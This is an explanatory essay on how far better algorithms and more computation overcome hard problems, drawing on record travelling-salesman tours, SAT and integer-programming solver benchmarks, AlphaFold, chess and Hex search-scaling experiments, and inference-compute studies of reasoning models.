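In March 2025, the mathematician William Cook and three colleagues finished computing the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no other order would save even one second of the estimated walking time. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's estimate that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the most efficient route between just 22 cities. That is roughly right for a program that checks a billion tours a second, one at a time.

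Such a proof shows that no tour can be shorter than a certain length. The solver first allows the salesman to use fractions of a link between two stops. This turns the task into a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. The solver then adds rules that every real tour satisfies.

For example, suppose six cities form two groups of three, with links of length 1 inside each group and length 10 between the groups. A tour uses two links at every city, so the first rule is that the fractions at each city add up to two. The shortest solution under this rule is a separate triangle in each group, with a total length of 6, which isn't a tour. A tour must also cross between the groups at least twice. With that rule added, the total can't be less than 24. A tour of length 24 exists, so the program can prove that no tour is shorter without comparing it with the other 59.

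On a large map the program adds a great many of these rules, known as cutting planes. When adding more no longer raises the bound, it picks a link and splits the problem into two subproblems, one for tours that use the link and one for tours that don't.

Finding the Korean tour was much easier than proving it optimal, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. Keld Helsgaun used his program LKH, which looks for good tours without proving anything about them, and within an hour had a tour only 0.09 percent longer than the optimum. He found the optimal tour the next day. The proof took another three months and most of the project's 44 years of processor time, spread over many processors.

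The same group's tour of 49,687 British pubs had taken about 250 years of processor time. For the larger Korean tour, the group spent longer choosing how to split each subproblem, and needed 2,121 subproblems instead of 557,271. The group doesn't know whether the new strategy is that much better or the Korean map happened to suit it.

The University of Waterloo also keeps a list of record sizes for exact solutions, which rise from 49 cities in 1954 to 2,392 in 1987 and 85,900 in 2006. The 85,900 "cities" come from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories, according to the university's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. Solving it took over 136 years of processor time, so Cook, Espinoza and colleagues (2008) published a proof of optimality that a computer can check without repeating the search. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, however. The university's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists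 a tour of only 33,708 places in Burma that may still be up to 0.031 percent too long.

The World Tour, with 1,904,711 cities, is far larger. The best known tour, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is about 7.5 million kilometres long and 44 metres shorter than the previous record, according to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*. A lower bound from 2007 shows that it is at most 0.0471 percent, or about 3,500 kilometres, longer than the optimum. Improvements since June 2003 have shortened the best known tour by a total of 0.036 percent. For a tour of more than two million stars, the remaining gap is about 0.002 percent, going by the figures in *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*.

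On these instances, a superintelligence could shorten the route by at most a few hundredths of a percent. The possible gain is small because existing methods already find nearly optimal routes, not because the problem is NP-hard.

### How a satisfiability solver works

A satisfiability (SAT) solver decides whether the variables in a formula can each be set to true or false so that every condition in the formula is met, as in 3-SAT but with conditions of any length. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the best worst-case methods for 3-SAT can guarantee an answer within a day only for formulas with up to about 118 variables. According to Fichte (2026), in *Modern SAT Solving*, the largest formula in the first solver competition, in 1991, had 215 variables, and solvers now handle formulas with up to 15 or 20 million. Many of these formulas come from checking hardware and software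 for errors.

Most modern solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. It works as follows on a small rota with five conditions:

- A: If Ana and Cleo both work, Dan works.
- B: If Cleo works, Eve works.
- C: Dan and Eve do not both work.
- D: Cleo or Eve works.
- E: Ben or Finn works.

1. The solver guesses that Ana works. This forces nothing else, so it guesses that Ben works, and then that Cleo works.
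2. It works out the consequences. Condition A now forces Dan to work and condition B forces Eve to work, which breaks condition C.
3. It traces the conflict back to its causes. Dan works because Ana and Cleo do, and Eve works because Cleo does. Ben had nothing to do with it. The solver therefore adds a new condition to the list: Ana and Cleo do not both work.
4. It jumps back to the earliest point at which the new condition would have forced something. That is just after the guess about Ana, so it also drops the guess about Ben.
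5. It works out the consequences again. Cleo can't work, so condition D forces Eve to work and condition C rules out Dan. The solver guesses once more that Ben works, and every condition holds.

Older programs reversed their latest guess without recording why it had failed. If 20 irrelevant guesses came between the ones about Ana and Cleo, such a program might run into the same conflict up to a million times. The learned condition rules out that conflict in every later branch of the search.

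If no rota is possible, the solver eventually derives a contradiction that doesn't depend on any guess, and the steps leading to it form a proof. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (2023) mentions one such proof, about Pythagorean triples, that fills more than 200 terabytes. Another program can check it, though it is too long for a person to read.

Fichte's lecture also includes an experiment by Hadi Katebi and colleagues, who switched off one feature of a solver at a time. With every feature on, it solved 9,068 formulas. It solved 4,231 fewer without clause learning, 2,136 fewer without a rule that favours guesses about statements involved in recent conflicts, and 415 fewer without occasional restarts, which drop all the guesses but keep the learned conditions.

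### Better methods and faster computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, measured how much of the progress came from hardware. They ran modern solvers on a 1999 Pentium III computer and old solvers on a 2019 server, with 15 minutes per formula. The table shows how many of 200 formulas the solvers in each group solved on average.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
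|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Three solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New hardware alone added 27 formulas, new methods alone added 41, and the two together added 138. The benefit of hardware varied greatly between solvers. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 formulas on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, whereas siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. Fichte and colleagues call the contest between hardware and methods close. No old solver on the new computer, and no new solver on the old one, solved more than 106 formulas, but the three solvers in each group together solved 124. Fichte and colleagues chose a set of formulas that wasn't entirely out of reach of the old solvers or the old computer, so the result may not hold for other sets.

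Integer programming means choosing numbers, some of which must be whole, to maximize or minimize a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits. An airline might use it to decide how many aircraft of each type to put on each route. Solvers first ignore the whole-number requirement, then add cutting planes and split the problem, much as they do for the travelling salesman.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best commercial solvers of around 2001 with those of 2020. On instances both generations could solve, better algorithms made the solvers about 50 times faster on average. Computers became about 20 times faster over the same period, so the combined speedup was about a thousandfold.

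The larger change was that the new solvers could handle instances the old ones couldn't. Of 240 instances in a standard collection, 149 could not be solved by any old solver in a full day on a modern computer. The new solvers typically solved these in less than two minutes.

More computing time did much less for the old solvers. Raising the time limit from two hours to a day, a 12-fold increase, let them solve only 14 more instances across the whole study. Koch and colleagues conclude that more and faster processor cores will not make many more instances solvable, and that doing so will take better algorithms. But they also see diminishing returns to algorithms, because each new idea helps with a smaller share of instances than the last.

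Other papers give much larger speedups than theirs. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that algorithms alone made integer programming 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) estimates that it has become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, including hardware gains. Such figures depend on how researchers count instances that the old solver never finished. Koch and colleagues show that the same test can yield a speedup of 37 or 8,125 times, depending on the time limit and the penalty for unsolved instances.

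Hans Mittelmann, who has run public comparisons of solvers for over 20 years, reports in his talk *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019, updated March 2026) that the commercial solver COPT now solves 219 of the same 240 instances within two hours each. Gurobi, another commercial solver, solved 227 in 2023. So few instances remain unsolved that the collection can no longer show much progress.

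The benchmark may also overstate the performance of solvers whose developers have tuned them to it. When Mittelmann reran the test after shuffling the rows and columns of each instance in a new way, OptVerse, a solver from Huawei, solved 210 instances instead of 218, and its average time rose from 117 to 173 seconds. COPT got faster in the same rerun. Shuffling doesn't change the mathematical problem, so OptVerse's decline is consistent with tuning, though chance could also have contributed.

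Graphics processors, which no leading solver used in 2020, now help find plans. In Mittelmann's tests, the solver cuOpt, running on a graphics processor, found a valid plan for 225 of 233 instances, compared with an average of 227 for commercial solvers. It proved its plan optimal for only 57 instances, compared with the commercial solvers' average of 180.

Better methods, which people found, helped much more on these problems than faster search did. A system better at finding such methods might therefore gain more than the growth rates suggest, although it would start from solvers that already handle most of the standard instances.

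### Why so many large formulas are easy

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the success of solvers.

A random 3-SAT formula has n statements, each true or false, and r × n random conditions, each involving three of the statements. Any given assignment of true and false meets a condition with probability 7/8, so the expected number of assignments that meet them all is 2^n × (7/8)^(rn). If r is above about 5.2, this number shrinks towards zero as n grows. In experiments, formulas switch from almost always solvable to almost never solvable at a lower ratio, about 4.3 conditions per statement, and the hardest formulas cluster there. Formulas with far fewer conditions are easier because they have many solutions, and those with far more are easier because contradictions appear sooner. This pattern is well established for random formulas, but *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability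 Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) points out that they differ sharply from the formulas that arise in checking industrial hardware and software.

A "backdoor" is a set of statements that, once settled, makes the rest of a formula easy. If 20 statements out of a million form a backdoor, a solver needs to try at most about a million combinations instead of 2^1,000,000. Some structured formulas have small backdoors. These are another proposed explanation for solvers' speed on industrial formulas, but *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) reports that industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and that backdoor size is only weakly related to a solver's running time.

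A formula can be drawn as a network that links any two statements appearing in the same condition. Treewidth measures how far this network is from being a tree. When the treewidth k is small, a program can solve a formula with n statements piece by piece, tracking only about k statements at a time, in roughly 2^k × n steps. This guarantee is proven but rarely applies, because industrial formulas often have large treewidth.

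Industrial formulas usually have community structure, meaning clusters of statements with many conditions inside each cluster and few between clusters. Solvers tend to be faster on formulas with more of this structure. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that satisfiability remains NP-hard even for formulas with good community structure, so it can't fully explain why solvers do well on industrial formulas. A newer explanation based on clusters within clusters matches running times more closely, but its guarantees require unrealistic assumptions.

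Smoothed analysis offers an explanation of why solvers often do better than their worst case on problems that contain numbers. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2001 that the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, takes polynomial time on average when small random errors are added to every number in a worst-case instance. Without those errors, it takes exponentially many steps on some contrived instances. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking showed a similar result for the knapsack problem. No such result can hold for exact solutions of problems that stay NP-hard when all the numbers are small, such as the travelling salesman problem, unless NP problems have fast randomised algorithms. The explanation also doesn't cover satisfiability, because its formulas contain no such numbers.

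*Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* concludes that no known measure both fits real formulas and guarantees that a solver will be fast on them. Fichte says "We don't fully know" how theory explains solvers' speed. Without such a measure, running a solver on a new kind of problem is the only reliable way to find out whether it is easy. Solvers' success in checking circuits is therefore weak evidence about how they would do on a very different task, such as planning a military campaign.

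### Where solvers fail

Solvers that use clause learning fail on some small, simple formulas. Suppose 21 meetings at the same hour each need their own room, and there are only 20 rooms. A person sees at once that this is impossible, but a basic SAT solver doesn't count the meetings and rooms. It derives each new condition by combining two earlier ones, one containing a statement and the other its opposite. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that for these "pigeonhole formulas", with n + 1 meetings and n rooms, every proof of this kind needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n.

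An integer programming solver can add up the conditions and find a contradiction, because the meetings need at least 21 rooms and the rooms can hold at most 20 meetings. Some SAT solvers now have rules for detecting and using such counts. Pigeonhole formulas are therefore hard only for a particular method, and a system that recognised the pattern would avoid the exponential search.

Nobody has published a comparable shortcut for well-designed ciphers. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* notes that solvers still do poorly on certain cryptographic and random formulas. Fichte and colleagues ran a modern solver on a collection of formulas from the early 1990s. It solved almost all of them in under a second but timed out on large "parity learning" problems, which require the solver to identify a hidden set of bits from examples that state whether the set contains an odd or even number of ones. Some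 of the examples are wrong. Changing one bit switches odd to even, so a nearly correct guess looks no better than a bad one.

Solvers fail on some problems from ordinary applications. Koch and colleagues list five integer programming instances from a 2003 collection that remained unsolved despite substantial effort. One of them, "protfold", probably comes from protein folding, judging by its name.

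### Protein folding

Naam listed some kinds of protein folding among the problems that are exponentially hard. Theorists have proved hardness results for simplified models of folding. The best known model treats a protein as a chain of beads on a grid, where some of the beads repel water. The task is to fold the chain so that as many water-repelling beads as possible sit next to each other. Two groups proved in 1998 that finding the best fold is NP-hard, one for flat grids and the other for three-dimensional ones.

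In November 2020 Google DeepMind announced a version of AlphaFold that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* describes AlphaFold's predictions as nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements, but notes that scientists disputed whether this solved protein folding. Gwern cites AlphaFold as a counterexample to Naam's argument.

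AlphaFold's success doesn't contradict the hardness proofs, for three reasons.

The hardness proofs cover every possible chain, whereas AlphaFold mainly has to predict natural proteins. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, a chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes, yet many proteins fold within seconds. A protein that needed an exponential search to find its shape would be useless to a cell. Evolution has mostly kept proteins that fold quickly and reliably, so natural proteins are a heavily selected sample of easy instances.

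AlphaFold also has information that the theoretical problem leaves out. It learned from well over 100,000 structures measured in laboratories, and it compares each protein with related ones from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often accompanies a change in the other, so the comparison gives clues about which parts of the chain lie close together. AlphaFold's accuracy falls when few related sequences are known.

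Finally, AlphaFold solves a different problem by predicting the shape that a protein probably takes, without searching for the lowest-energy shape or proving that it has found it. A biologist who wants to know where a drug might bind usually needs only the prediction.

AlphaFold shows that it was wrong to infer from the NP-hardness of protein folding that machines would not predict protein structures well. It is weaker evidence that thinking alone can overcome hardness, because it depended on decades of laboratory measurements. A similar success is less likely for a planning problem that lacks comparable data, or one that no process like evolution has filtered for easy instances.

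### Which problems people pose

Two selection effects distort the record of solver performance in opposite directions. Koch and colleagues note that people seldom add an instance to a test collection if a solver handles it easily on the first try, which makes the collections harder than everyday work. But people also formulate problems in ways that current solvers can handle. Formulations that don't work rarely reach a collection, which makes the collections easier than the full range of problems people would like to solve.

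A solver's success also depends partly on the skill of the person who translates the problem into a formula. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* says that using a solver well often requires detailed knowledge of the subject, and lists finding good encodings as an open challenge. Adding statements to a formula can make it faster to solve, even though the additions enlarge the space of possible choices.

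The second effect also hides possible gains from greater intelligence. A railway that can't optimize its national timetable as a whole might optimize each region's timetable separately. The record would then include several problems solved to proven optimality, but no measure of how much better a single national timetable could have been, because nobody computed one.

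## Experiments on search in board games

Solvers' performance over time reflects changes in hardware, methods and the choice of problems. Board games allow cleaner tests because a program can play thousands of games against a copy of itself that differs only in search time. They are also a fair test of the intractability argument, since chess and Go are provably intractable under some rules when generalized to boards of any size.

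### Elo ratings

Researchers usually report the results as Elo ratings. A player rated d points above its opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The expected score is 64 percent with a 100-point lead, 76 percent with a 200-point lead, and 91 percent with a 400-point lead.

Only differences in rating are meaningful, and only among players who have faced the same opponents. Human tournaments and engine rating lists are separate pools, so a chess engine rated 3600 is not exactly 800 points better than a grandmaster rated 2800.

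### One more ply

In 1982 Ken Thompson had Belle, then the world champion among chess programs, play against itself with one side looking one ply further ahead. The extra ply added 246 Elo on average at depths from 3 to 8 plies, with no sign of a decline. In a second experiment a year later, Thompson and Joe Condon measured a gain of 217 Elo per ply. If Belle's pruning was close to ideal, each ply required about six times as much computation as the last, so these gains amount to roughly 90 Elo per doubling of computation.

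Each of these matches had only 20 games. A score of 16 out of 20 suggests a lead of about 240 Elo but is consistent with any lead from about 60 to 420. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) reviewed seven such experiments from 1982 to 1997 and concluded that none had enough games to show whether the gains shrink with depth. He estimated that each match would need at least 1,000 games.

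Heinz then played 14,650 games between copies of Fritz 6, a leading commercial program of the time. The gain from an extra ply fell from 169 Elo when a 7-ply search played a 6-ply search to 84 Elo when a 12-ply search played an 11-ply search. The deeper searcher lost about 11 percent of its games throughout. Its wins fell from 56 percent in the shallowest match to 36 percent in the deepest, and draws rose from 31 to 52 percent. Haworth later recalculated the statistics and found the evidence for diminishing returns stronger than Heinz had reported.

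The programs kept changing their choices as they searched deeper. Heinz describes an experiment in which the program Crafty searched 347 positions to 14 plies. At each ply from 9 to 14, it switched to a new best move in about 15 to 17 percent of positions. However, the new move may not be much better than the old one, and only match results directly measure whether it is.

### Elo per doubling in modern engines

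Stockfish is the strongest chess engine on the main rating lists, and its developers publish their measurements on a page called *Useful data*. In an older test, they played two copies against each other, giving one a minute for the whole game plus 0.6 seconds per move and the other eight times as much. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, a lead of 218 Elo, or 73 per doubling. The developers' figures imply that an eightfold increase was worth more in games with a sixth of that time, about 390 Elo, or 130 per doubling.

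*time odds matches*, a set of experiments from October 2021, compared 11 engines at 1 to 16 seconds per move. The table shows how much Elo four of them gained from each doubling of thinking time.

| Engine and approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Draws in first and last match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 (2700) | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 39%, 44% |
| Clover 2.4 (3200) | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 58%, 69% |
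| Stockfish 11 (3500) | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 65%, 76% |
| Stockfish 14 (3700) | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 84%, 89% |

Small differences between neighbouring cells are probably noise, but it is clear that stronger engines gain less from each doubling and that most engines gain less as their thinking time grows. Fruit's gains barely decline, even though its search tree also grows exponentially with depth, so exponential growth alone can't explain why Stockfish 14 gains so little.

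### How draws compress the scale

Extra computation has a diminishing payoff largely because strong engines rarely lose from a level position. If an engine makes a losing mistake in one game out of ten and draws the rest, even a perfect opponent can score only 55 percent against it, a lead of 35 Elo. Extra computation cannot give any opponent a larger lead over that engine.

The Stockfish project's FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly stronger, but because most games were drawn, its lead is only about 60 Elo. Engine testers therefore often start games from openings that favour one side, and have the engines play each opening twice with colours reversed. When Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14 at the longer time control, its lead was 164 Elo from such openings and 72 from ordinary ones. A measure based on the ratio of game pairs won to game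 pairs lost was similar for both sets of openings, at 221 and 205.

The decline therefore looks steeper when draws are counted. If we leave them out of Heinz's results, the value of an extra ply falls from 250 Elo in his shallowest match to 191 in his deepest, a drop of about a quarter. With draws included, it falls from 159 to 84, or nearly half. The engine tester Adam Hair reported the same effect for another program, Gaviota, in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*.

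In a test where just under half the games were draws, Stockfish 17.1 gained 29 Elo from a 20 percent advantage in time, equivalent to roughly 100 Elo per doubling of time. Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a forum post from March 2026, puts the current gain for top engines at almost zero per doubling, compared with about 70 Elo in the past. That may be roughly right for long games from level positions.

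The diminishing returns are real for a player who needs to win, because extra search helps little once the opponent can hold a draw. For a player with other goals, the draws may make the decline an illusion. Even when the decline is real, it occurs because the game limits how good a result a player can get, not because searching deeper is hard. A planner would face the same limit only where existing plans were already close to the best possible, as solvers' travelling salesman tours are.

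### What better software is worth

Changes to chess engines have improved play as much as large increases in thinking time would. In short games, Stockfish 14 needed six times as much time to play about as well as Stockfish 17. In games six times as long, it needed about 16 times as much. The newer program's advantage, measured in computation, was therefore greater in the longer games.

One reason is that newer versions discard more moves. According to the Stockfish FAQ, Stockfish 15.1 considers an average of about 1.5 moves per ply in a search to depth 50, whereas ideal alpha-beta pruning considers about six. At 1.5 moves per ply, a thousand times more computation adds about 17 plies, compared with 1.9 for a search that examines all 35 moves. Stockfish 10 examines about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49 from the starting position. This comparison overstates the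 improvement, because a search that discards more moves can also miss more at the same nominal depth. Stockfish overlooks some short checkmates that an exhaustive search would find sooner, according to the FAQ. Match results measure the improvement better, and they also show a large gain.

### Playing with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position, assigns a probability to each move, and estimates who will win. Monte Carlo tree search then explores promising moves, uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to, and searches further along the moves with the best results. DeepMind rated the full program at 5,185 Elo and the network alone, playing the move it rated most probable without search, at 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point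 in 200,000 games against the full program.

The difference is so large partly because search also produced the training data. AlphaGo Zero trained its network to predict the moves its search selected, and the better network improved the next search. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that programs of this kind gained more from extra thinking time than conventional engines did.

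Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess network with 6.3 million parameters in two and a half days, on hardware that cost $43 to rent. He tested it against Stockfish 13, varying the number of simulated continuations ("searches") per move. He also trained a network 13 times smaller to imitate the first one.

| Searches per move | Larger network | Smaller network |
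|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | – |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

Each tenfold increase in search adds less than the one before: 469, then 189, then 137 Elo for the larger network. Braun ran more searches in parallel at the two highest settings, which may have reduced the gains there. The smaller network with 100,000 searches is slightly weaker than the larger one with 1,000, so better judgement of positions added more strength than a hundredfold increase in search did.

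Networks can also play well without searching during the game. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a large network to imitate Stockfish's judgements. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 on the website Lichess, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) calls this grandmaster-level strength, but points out that the method distils a search-based program into a network. Stockfish had already done the search when it evaluated the training positions.

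The strongest programs still search. On one April 2026 list of engine ratings, Stockfish had 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open version of DeepMind's approach, had 3444.

### Training against thinking in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used the game Hex to measure how the value of computation changes with problem size. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The study made use of the fact that Hex cannot end in a draw and that experimenters can make it harder by enlarging the board.

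Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaGo Zero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying their size and length of training. He saved 2,800 versions during training, had them play one another, and matched the best against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. For each board size, he plotted the highest rating that any version reached with a given amount of training compute.

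The curves had the same shape on every board. Below a certain amount of compute, the networks played no better than random. Above it, each tenfold increase added about 500 Elo until play was essentially perfect and the curve flattened. The compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the side of the board grew by one. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones well.

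On the sloping part of the curve, a player with twice as much compute as its opponent won roughly two-thirds of games. Jones points out that the same is true of a simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, though Jones says the match may be a coincidence. This game applies the best-of-N model to a contest, and it shows that modest improvements in the best plan can still bring frequent wins.

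Jones also varied the size of the search during play. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times as much inference compute with no loss of strength. He had expected search during play to need much less compute than training for the same gain. He suggests the trade is nearly even because search improves play in one position, while training has to improve it across all positions. Training also happens only once, so it becomes the more efficient use of compute as a program plays more games.

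*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) extended this work to Connect Four and Pentago and found similar relationships. The paper measures strength on a scale where a player twice as strong as its opponent wins twice as often as it loses. On that scale, strength in Jones's Hex data grows roughly as compute to the power 1.3, so ten times the compute makes a player about 20 times as strong. Each added unit of compute therefore gains fewer Elo points than the last but raises the odds of winning by more.

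### Search in games with hidden information

Search is harder in poker because the value of a bet depends on what the opponent infers from it, which depends on how the program would have bet with other cards. The program therefore has to work out a strategy for every hand it might hold.

Libratus, a poker program built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. It computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then searched for a more precise one during each hand. Brown said in a 2024 talk that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds per hand had improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer. Extra search replaced far less training compute in Hex, so Jones's exchange rate does not carry over from one game to another. *A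 Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* adds that researchers have since improved play through both training and search in other games, including Diplomacy, where players negotiate in ordinary language.

### What a hundredfold advantage is worth

A hundredfold advantage in computation equals about 6.6 doublings. In the 2021 matches, Fruit gained 471 Elo from its first four doublings. If each later doubling adds 112 Elo, the total gain is about 770 Elo, for an expected score of 98.8 percent. Stockfish 14 gained 112 Elo from its first four doublings, and the same method gives a total of about 175 Elo, for an expected score of 73 percent.

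| Player | Gain from 100 times more computation | Expected score against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Hex network, more training, short of perfect play | about 1,000 Elo | 99.7% |
| Fruit 2.1, starting from one second per move | about 770 | 98.8% |
| Braun's network, from 100 to 10,000 searches | 658 | 97.8% |
| Braun's network, from 1,000 to 100,000 searches | 326 | 87% |
| Stockfish 14, starting from one second per move | about 175 | 73% |

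Such a match would be more one-sided than even the last row suggests. With only an eightfold time advantage, 16 seconds against two, Stockfish 14 won about 24 percent of its games, lost about 1 percent and drew the rest.

### Two readings of the same results

The experiments support the claim that each doubling of computation tends to improve play less than the one before, at least among strong chess engines, but not the conclusion that much greater ability brings only slightly better results. In Jones's measurements of Hex, a hundredfold increase in training compute extends perfect play to boards only two or three rows larger, but a player with that advantage wins almost every game against its rival on a board that neither has mastered.

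In Gwern's reconstruction of the argument, the third step holds for Hex because the better player can solve only slightly larger instances, but the fourth fails because the reward for doing so is not slight. Gwern uses chess to make a similar point about how advantages add up. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and Gwern puts the best engine of 2016 at 3358, which gives the engine an expected score of 94 percent in a single game and about a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match. The calculation treats ratings from two separate pools as comparable and ignores draws, so the exact figures mean little, but the Stockfish FAQ likewise describes the gap between engines and people as so large that it can hardly be measured.

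*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows why people can look at the same progress and disagree about whether returns have run out. It compares two developers who both benefit from better hardware and methods, one whose spending on computation grows exponentially and one whose spending stays fixed. The gap between them eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, but it keeps growing on an unlimited measure that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. A chess engine's score against human champions cannot exceed 100 percent, and engines are already close to that. Ratings among engines can keep rising for longer, until play is perfect or every game is a draw.

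### Why games may mislead

Looking further ahead helps much more in board games such as chess than in business or war, because a program that knows the rules can simulate any sequence of moves without error. Planners in business or war have to rely on forecasts, in which small errors accumulate. If each step of a forecast is right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, a 20-step forecast is entirely right only 36 percent of the time.

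Exact simulation also lets a program practice almost without limit. Braun's network learned from 3.25 million complete games in less than three days, whereas nobody can run millions of trial elections or product launches. And a game has a fixed goal that a program can check. In many real decisions, people disagree about what counts as success or learn only years later whether a plan worked, so a program has less to learn from and a search has no reliable score to maximize.

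Other features of games make extra thinking look less valuable than it might be elsewhere. A chess player can do no better than win, and a careful opponent can usually hold a draw. The board never grows, and a player can't use an early advantage to buy more pieces or change the rules. Outside games, a firm that plans better than its rivals can reinvest its profits, and an engineer can redesign a problem to make it easier. Winner-takes-all scoring, however, makes extra thinking look more valuable, because it turns a narrow advantage into a complete victory. The results for games therefore apply most directly to contests where players can model the situation accurately and a small lead decides the outcome.

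## Experiments on reasoning models given more time to think

Researchers have run similar experiments on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. These models work on software, mathematics and other tasks that have no fixed set of legal moves and where it's often unclear whether an answer is right. Researchers usually measure how much computation a model uses on a task in tokens, the words and parts of words it reads and writes.

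### Ways to spend more computation on an answer

The simplest way to give a reasoning model more time to think is to let it write a longer chain of reasoning. It can then test an intermediate result, detect a mistake and start again.

A program can also ask the model the same question many times and choose among the answers. It might take a vote, choosing the most common answer, or use a checker. Some checkers are exact, such as a set of tests that software must pass. Others are language models that estimate how likely an answer is to be right.

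In a tree search, the program scores unfinished solutions and extends only the promising ones, as AlphaGo Zero does with sequences of moves. This requires a scoring method that can distinguish good unfinished solutions from bad ones.

Teams of agents are a more recent option. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files and running code. Several agents can divide a task or look for errors in each other's work.

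Whether a model does better with one long attempt or several shorter ones depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the two. Separate attempts helped most on questions that a model answers without tools. They helped least on tasks such as repairing software, probably because each new attempt has to repeat the early work.

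### The first measurements

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates from the charts that accuracy rose from about 20 to about 80 percent with a hundred times more computation per question, and from about 33 to about 66 percent with a hundred times more reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards the model for right answers. In both charts, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation. OpenAI left the numbers off the computation axes, so outsiders couldn't tell how much computation o1 had used.

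Charlie Snell and three colleagues gave a model competition mathematics problems and compared having it revise an answer with searching among many answers. Choosing the method to suit each problem's difficulty matched the accuracy of simple repeated sampling with about a quarter of the computation. Extra thinking could make a small model better than one 14 times larger on problems the small model sometimes solved, but it helped very little on the hardest problems.

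In "Large Language Monkeys", Bradley Brown and colleagues asked a model to fix bugs in real software. It fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt each, and produced at least one working fix for 56 percent with 250 attempts each. On mathematics word problems, the share with at least one right answer rose above 95 percent after 10,000 samples. But voting and learned checkers, which were used to choose among the answers, stopped improving after a few hundred samples, so most of the additional right answers went unrecognised.

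### What larger budgets have bought since

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit. When the record of a model's work grew too long, the model summarised it and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right.

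AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises these results along with AISI's tests of hacking skills. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent on two software benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic fields, the gain was about 22 percent by five million tokens. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

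Agents solved about 8 percent of the hacking tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens. For such tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The success rate therefore follows a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the budget, as in o1's charts.

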